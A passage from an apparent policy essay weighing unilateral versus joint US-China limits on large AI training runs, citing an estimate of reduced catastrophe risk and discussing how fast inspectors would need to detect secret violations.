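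A limit on American companies alone would put their lead at risk, which is a serious objection to a long slowdown by one country. Gan calculates that a common rule delaying the three companies by at most 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. But they would then take 30 months instead of 18, and at that pace a seven-month lead would last only 17 or 18 months if China continued at full speed.

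If both countries accepted a limit, the size of the American lead would determine how quickly inspectors had to catch a violation. Suppose the two governments stopped all large training runs and China secretly resumed. If each month of cheating gained it a month of progress, inspectors would have seven months to discover the violation before the United States lost its lead. China would have no such margin, because American cheating would widen the gap from the first day. China would also be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the limit lasted. To get China to sign, the United States might have to offer something in return, such as looser chip controls, which would reduce the lead that made the agreement safe for Americans.
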